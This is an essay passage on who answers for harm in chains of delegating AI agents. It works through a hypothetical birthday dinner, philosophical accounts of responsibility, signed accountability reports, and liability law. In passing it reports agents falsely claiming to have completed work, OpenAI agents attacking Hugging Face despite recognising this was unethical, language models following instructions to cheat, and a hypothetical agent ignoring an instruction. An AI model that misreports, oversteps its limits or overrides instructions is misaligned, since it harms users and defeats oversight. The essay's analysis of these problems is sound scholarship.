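Developers also train models to follow rules about whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level that the model uses to resolve conflicts. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), instructions in a tool's output have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information. A subagent's reply usually reaches the orchestrator as tool output. If the venue agent reports that "Ana has approved the extra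 €50", the assistant has only that agent's claim, not an approval from Ana.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) has rules for chains of agents. When Claude directs subagents, it has the role towards them that a user or deploying business normally has towards Claude, so they should generally follow its instructions. But if an agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, rather than as the approval itself. Authority to approve can't grow as agents delegate it down the chain. This is much the same principle as the shrinking scope, but here the model has to apply it.

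Suppose the venue agent tells the messaging agent that a €3,050 bill is fine. The venue agent's own limit was €3,000, so it had no authority to approve it. The messaging agent should look for Ana's approval or ask for it, and be more careful the harder the payment would be to undo.

Training makes this behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Muruaga argues that telling a model to ask before it deletes something isn't equivalent to a gateway that blocks the deletion until somebody approves. Ana can have both safeguards for the €3,050 bill. The messaging agent asks, she signs for that bill on her phone, and the restaurant's software accepts her signature. But an agent has to notice for itself that the stairs are a problem, and it can do that only if it knows about the wheelchair.

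## Who answers for what the last agent does

Suppose no gateway stops the messaging agent from sending the details of the dinner to Ana's whole family. That evening her mother calls to ask what to wear. Ana wants an explanation and, if possible, compensation. The company behind her assistant says the assistant's brief covered everything needed to choose a restaurant. The booking company says nobody told its agent the dinner was a surprise, and the messaging company says its agent followed instructions.

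All three are telling the truth. Under the rule on legal subagents, whichever company took on Ana's job may be legally responsible for what the others did, but a company can owe her money without being to blame. Two arguments, both older than today's language models, suggest that nobody is to blame in a case like hers.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observes that many officials contribute to a government decision in many different ways, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He calls this the "problem of many hands". It is easy to conclude from this that each official contributes too little to be blamed, and Ana's three companies might say the same of themselves.

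Thompson thinks a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped cause it and she wasn't acting in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials have excuses on both counts, but he finds that many of these excuses fail.

The companies' excuse fails too, because none of their contributions was small. If the assistant had included the prohibition and the other agents had passed it on, Ana's mother wouldn't have heard. She also wouldn't have heard if the venue agent had left it to Ana to tell the family, or if the messaging agent had asked whether to leave anyone out. When thousands of drivers pollute a city, each adds only a little, but in a chain each step depends on the one before, so one party can often prevent the whole result.

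This reasoning depends on whether the harm would have happened without a given act, so it fails when there is a backup. Suppose the venue agent had briefed two messaging agents from different companies, and both wrote to Ana's mother. Each company could say that she would have found out anyway. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. He borrows a better test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Both messages count as causes under this test, because each would have been necessary if the other hadn't been sent.

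The companies can also plead ignorance, since only the assistant had seen the prohibition. But Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The head of an oil company may not know that one drilling team will skip a procedure, but she should know that teams under pressure to finish quickly often take risks. Likewise, although the booking company couldn't have known about Ana's mother, it could have known that short briefs leave out conditions and that an agent told to message "the family" may write to somebody it shouldn't.

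Thompson accepts that some of the problem remains, because the harm an organisation does can be greater than all the individual faults combined, even after everyone has taken a fair share of the blame. In Ana's case, a few ordinary lapses in some short texts spoiled the surprise for her mother's eightieth birthday, which can't be repeated.

Thompson's remedy, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), is to ask who was responsible for the design. Somebody decided to leave a section for prohibitions out of the assistant's briefs, and somebody let the messaging agent write to a group of contacts without checking who was in it. Thompson wants organisations to appoint particular people to watch for such defects and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the defects remain. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, and he admits that these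 requirements can conflict.

He criticises the 9/11 Commission for reporting that "information was not shared" without naming who had failed to share it. Anyone wanting to prevent another failure couldn't tell from this which office to redesign. Ana has the same difficulty with the summary "booked and confirmed".

Naming an overseer is harder when three companies each design their own part of the chain. The assistant's provider is the obvious candidate, because it deals with Ana and its agent chose the next agent. But it could oversee the chain only if the other two companies let it see their records.

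### Machines that nobody can predict

The second argument, from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, is that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to do that. A machine that learns while in use can change its own behaviour in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

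One of Matthias's examples is an imaginary version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. Neither the parents nor Sony chose galloping. More careful programming wouldn't remove such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that we can know that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly without knowing who is responsible when one of the others strands a passenger.

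The messaging agent had instructions to write to the family, and it wrote to Ana's mother. The people who run it could have predicted this from the brief, though not the exact wording of the message, so the case isn't much like that of the galloping dog.

A closer parallel would be an agent that learns from its notes on earlier jobs that families reply faster when a grandmother is on the list, and so writes to Ana's mother despite instructions not to. Nobody told it to do this, and perhaps nobody could have been expected to foresee it.

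Himmelreich (2019) considers a similar argument about autonomous weapons and rejects its assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapons inflict harm. He also partly defends the general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The messaging company can't predict every message, but it decides whether its agent can write to any of Ana's contacts or only to those she has approved.

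This can't mean that people control everything they could have prevented by never starting. A mother could have prevented her adult son's burglaries by not having him, but she isn't responsible for them. The messaging company is different because it could easily have prevented the harm while still running its service. If the only way to prevent a particular harm were to have no agents, Matthias's argument would be harder to answer.

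Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. On his view, moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. Ana could ask the agent why it wrote to her mother, and the company could correct or withdraw it. These responses would be of some use to her, but an agent's account of its reasons may be inaccurate, and the agent has no money to compensate her.

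Kiener (2025) thinks the trouble is too many responsible parties, which he calls responsibility abundance. The term describes the original case well, since all three companies could have done better and Ana might have taken her mother's number off the list herself. The problem is then how to divide the responsibility, which is more ordinary than finding that no one is responsible.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) suggests that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because handing certain choices to machines can spare people from making painful ones. If the restaurant has only 19 seats, Ana might be relieved to let an agent decide which cousin to leave out. But nobody faced a painful choice about whether to tell her mother, so this argument doesn't excuse the message.

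Matthias discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. He also says holding someone responsible can mean either expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs or resenting what she did. If nobody could have foreseen the agent's theory about grandmothers, perhaps nobody deserves Ana's resentment. But the messaging company can still explain what its agent did and pay for the result.

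### Can a subagent's choice break the chain?

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) suggests another defence for the companies near the top. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to go out when a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire and the first didn't. In general, they think a later person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm. (This is a separate matter from deviant causal chains, where the question is whether someone achieved a result intentionally.)

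The assistant's provider would be wrong to compare the messaging agent to the man with the petrol. Even if software can make free choices, the agent had never seen Ana's prohibition, so its act wasn't informed. A human freelancer with the same brief wouldn't have broken the causal connection either. The rule also doesn't excuse people for what they tell others to do, because Hart and Honoré treat ordering or persuading someone to act as a separate ground of responsibility.

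The defence is stronger if the agent had read the prohibition. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical, so in some sense they were informed, but it is much harder to say whether they were free.

Even if they were, there is a good reason not to extend the rule to them. The man with the petrol can take the blame and pay for the trees, so it is fair to hold him responsible instead of the smoker. An agent can do neither, so if its choice broke the connection, the victim would have nobody to hold responsible. Companies could also reduce their own responsibility by giving their agents more independence, which is the opposite of what we should want.

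A person further along the chain can still break the connection. Suppose the messaging agent writes only to the right guests, and a cousin who knows about the surprise forwards the message to Ana's mother out of spite. The cousin, not the companies, has then spoiled the surprise. If an aunt forwards it without knowing it is a secret, her act isn't informed, so the companies may still have to explain why their message didn't mention the secret.

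### Blaming the nearest human

People looking for someone to blame may choose whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, attention focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the systems had made it hard for them to understand what was happening. Her close reading of a few accidents shows how this happens, but it can't establish how common it is.

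Suppose the messaging company pays Inês to approve large batches of messages. She sees "Dinner details, 19 recipients" among several hundred requests that morning and clicks "approve". The company can say that a human checked the message, but Inês couldn't see Ana's request, and nothing on her screen looked wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability. They want the approval screen to make people stop and think when the stakes are high, for example by asking them to justify their decision. They would keep these interruptions rare because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. But even a long pause wouldn't help Inês unless she could also see the prohibition.

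Sumner was also the only human watching when agents translated Bun, but it is fair to hold him accountable because he could read what they did, change their instructions and refuse to merge the code.

### When somebody else carries it out

People may also behave worse when they expect someone else to carry out the act. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In a 1974 experiment with Australian students, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann split this job between a "transmitter", who passed on the orders, and an "executant", who gave the shocks. Among the transmitters, 54% obeyed to the end, compared with 28% of the executants.

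The transmitters may have felt less responsible, or just found it easier because their own hands weren't on the switch. Milgram had found something similar. When participants did a minor task while somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 who gave the shocks themselves in a standard version.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied people who could earn money by having painful shocks given to another person. Brain scans showed less activity in regions linked to empathy when participants gave or relayed the order than when they delivered the shock themselves. Activity was about equally low in the first two roles, so making the decision didn't seem to produce more empathy for the victim than passing it on. But brain activity is an indirect measure of how responsible someone feels.

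Nils Köbis and colleagues tested delegation to machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*. In 13 studies with over 8,000 participants, many of the tasks involved reporting the result of a die roll, with more money for higher numbers. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the number themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a program in one of three ways:

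| How people instructed the program | Roughly how many were honest |
|---|---|
| By writing explicit rules | 75% |
| By choosing example data for it to learn from | 50% |
| By setting a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

By setting a goal, people could profit from lies without asking for them. The researchers also gave human agents and language models instructions that people had written in ordinary language. When the instructions called for full cheating, humans complied in about 25% to 40% of cases and the models in about 58% to 98%, depending on the model. So a human go-between sometimes checks a dishonest request, and these models did that much less often. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact rates may be out of date.

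Ana isn't trying to cheat anybody, but these results bear on who should answer for an agent's conduct. A booking platform could tell its agents to "maximise confirmed bookings" without mentioning lying to restaurants. If people who set vague goals didn't have to answer for the predictable consequences, they would have a reason to keep their goals vague.

### Reports that each agent signs

Ana can't hold anyone to account if she doesn't know what happened, and she can't watch agents she has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues propose "transitive accountability", in which each agent checks the one it delegated to and reports upwards. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, the process works like this:

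1. B monitors C and checks C's work.
2. B writes a short report, perhaps with a quality score and the resources C used, and signs it cryptographically.
3. B sends A its own finished work along with the signed reports from further down.
4. A checks B's work and checks that B verified C's work properly.

A therefore relies on B's ability to monitor C, which an outside body could certify. Liability follows the contracts, so B is responsible to A for its subcontractor's mistakes. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B can then claim from C.

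A signature proves who sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. Even a true report can fail to reveal a mistake. The messaging agent might correctly report "table confirmed, deposit paid, 19 family members informed" and sign it. The venue agent would compare this with its own brief, find that everything matched and sign as well. The assistant knows that only 18 guests should get a message, the party of 20 without Ana and her mother, so it could catch the mistake if the number reached it. It would not see the number if the venue agent shortened the report to "family informed".

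Mistakes in the reports also accumulate. Ana gets an accurate account only if four reports are correct: the payment tool's to the messaging agent, the messaging agent's to the venue agent, the venue agent's to the assistant, and the assistant's to Ana. If each is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are correct 0.95⁴ of the time, or about 81%. For all four to be correct 95% of the time, each would have to be correct about 98.7% of the time.

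The errors may not be independent, especially if the agents run on the same model. If all four links fail on the same cases, the final report is sound 95% of the time, but the later checks catch nothing that the first one missed. If they never fail on the same cases, the report is sound 80% of the time.

The average also hides which reports go wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 dinners have a serious problem, and the only mistake an agent makes is to turn bad news into good news, 5% of the time. Ana and 999 other users would then get these reports:

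| | User hears of a problem | User hears that all is well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dinners with a problem | 81 | 19 |
| 900 dinners without one | 0 | 900 |

Users would have good reason to trust the reassuring reports, since only about one in fifty is false. But nearly one in five of the problems would never be discovered, even though somebody ought to answer for them.

Agents sometimes misreport what they have done. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. False claims about completed work were among the failures. When 73 experienced users rated examples, they thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. They rated described scenarios, so the results don't measure how often users miss real failures.

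Complete records can help more than summaries. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had a planner, an executor and a critic answer 673 multiple-choice questions in turn and recorded every intermediate answer. If the final answer was wrong, the records showed where the mistake began. Barrak blamed the critic if it had changed the executor's correct answer, and the planner if all three agents had been wrong.

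Barrak also found that structured handovers could improve accuracy. With three copies of Claude, accuracy rose from 61% to 98% on the programming questions but stayed at about 80% on the logic questions.

This method of assigning blame needs a known right answer for every question, and Ana has none for her dinner. It also assigns blame to only one agent, in her case presumably the assistant, since the first error was in its brief. The messaging agent could have asked before writing to anyone, but the method would not count its failure to ask as a fault.

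The user also has to be able to use the records. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if users can work out what an agent did, on whose authority and for what objective, and can contest it. Four signed reports in a format that only programs read wouldn't meet that condition. A page showing Ana's request next to the list of people who got a message would come much closer.

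### Stopping points for liability

Because a user can't reasonably audit every agent in a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks". These are points, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, without passing any of it on, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability.

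A sensible place for one in Ana's chain is just before the messages go out. If the booking company accepts liability there, Ana can claim from it without finding out which agent made the mistake. If the agent stops instead, it can show her the 19 names, and she will see her mother's among them. Stopping is better for her because no payment can make the dinner a surprise again. If she only stood to lose a deposit, having the company accept liability would work just as well and save her a phone call.

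A company will often prefer to ask the user for approval, because asking is easy and moves the risk to the user. If Ana gets thirty requests in an afternoon and approves the one that includes her mother, she takes the blame for a mistake she had little chance of catching. A request should therefore transfer liability to her only if it shows her what she needs to know to refuse.

The same proposal includes a deposit that an agent forfeits if its work turns out to be bad. The task counts as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period. That suits a task whose result is visible at once, such as a translation. But if Ana books in March for a dinner in June and has only a week to object, she will lose her claim to the deposit long before anybody sees the staircase to the toilets. A later discovery would still lower the agent's reputation score but wouldn't compensate her.

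### Closing the gap by law

Matthias has more recently said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times (2023). Legislators have begun to do some of this without settling whether anyone is morally to blame.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. This rules out the simplest legal version of Matthias's argument and stops a company from treating its agent as the man with the petrol. But defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. So the three companies could blame one another, and Ana would still have to show that one of them owed her a legal duty.

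The law covers people who use AI as well as companies that make it. If Ana's agents reserved tables at three restaurants and abandoned two of them, she couldn't defend against the restaurants' claims just by saying the software had acted on its own.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they weren't at fault. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. In the case of the galloping dog, the injured child's family wouldn't have to prove that Sony could have predicted the gallop. They would still have to show that the dog was defective, although a court could presume this if technical complexity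 made it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive also helps when several companies are liable for the same damage. The injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

However, it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If a defective booking agent sends Ana's mother to a restaurant with a dangerous staircase and she falls, she may have a claim. It doesn't cover a spoiled surprise or a lost deposit. For those, Ana would probably have to rely on her contract with the assistant's provider, the only one of the three companies she knew she was dealing with.
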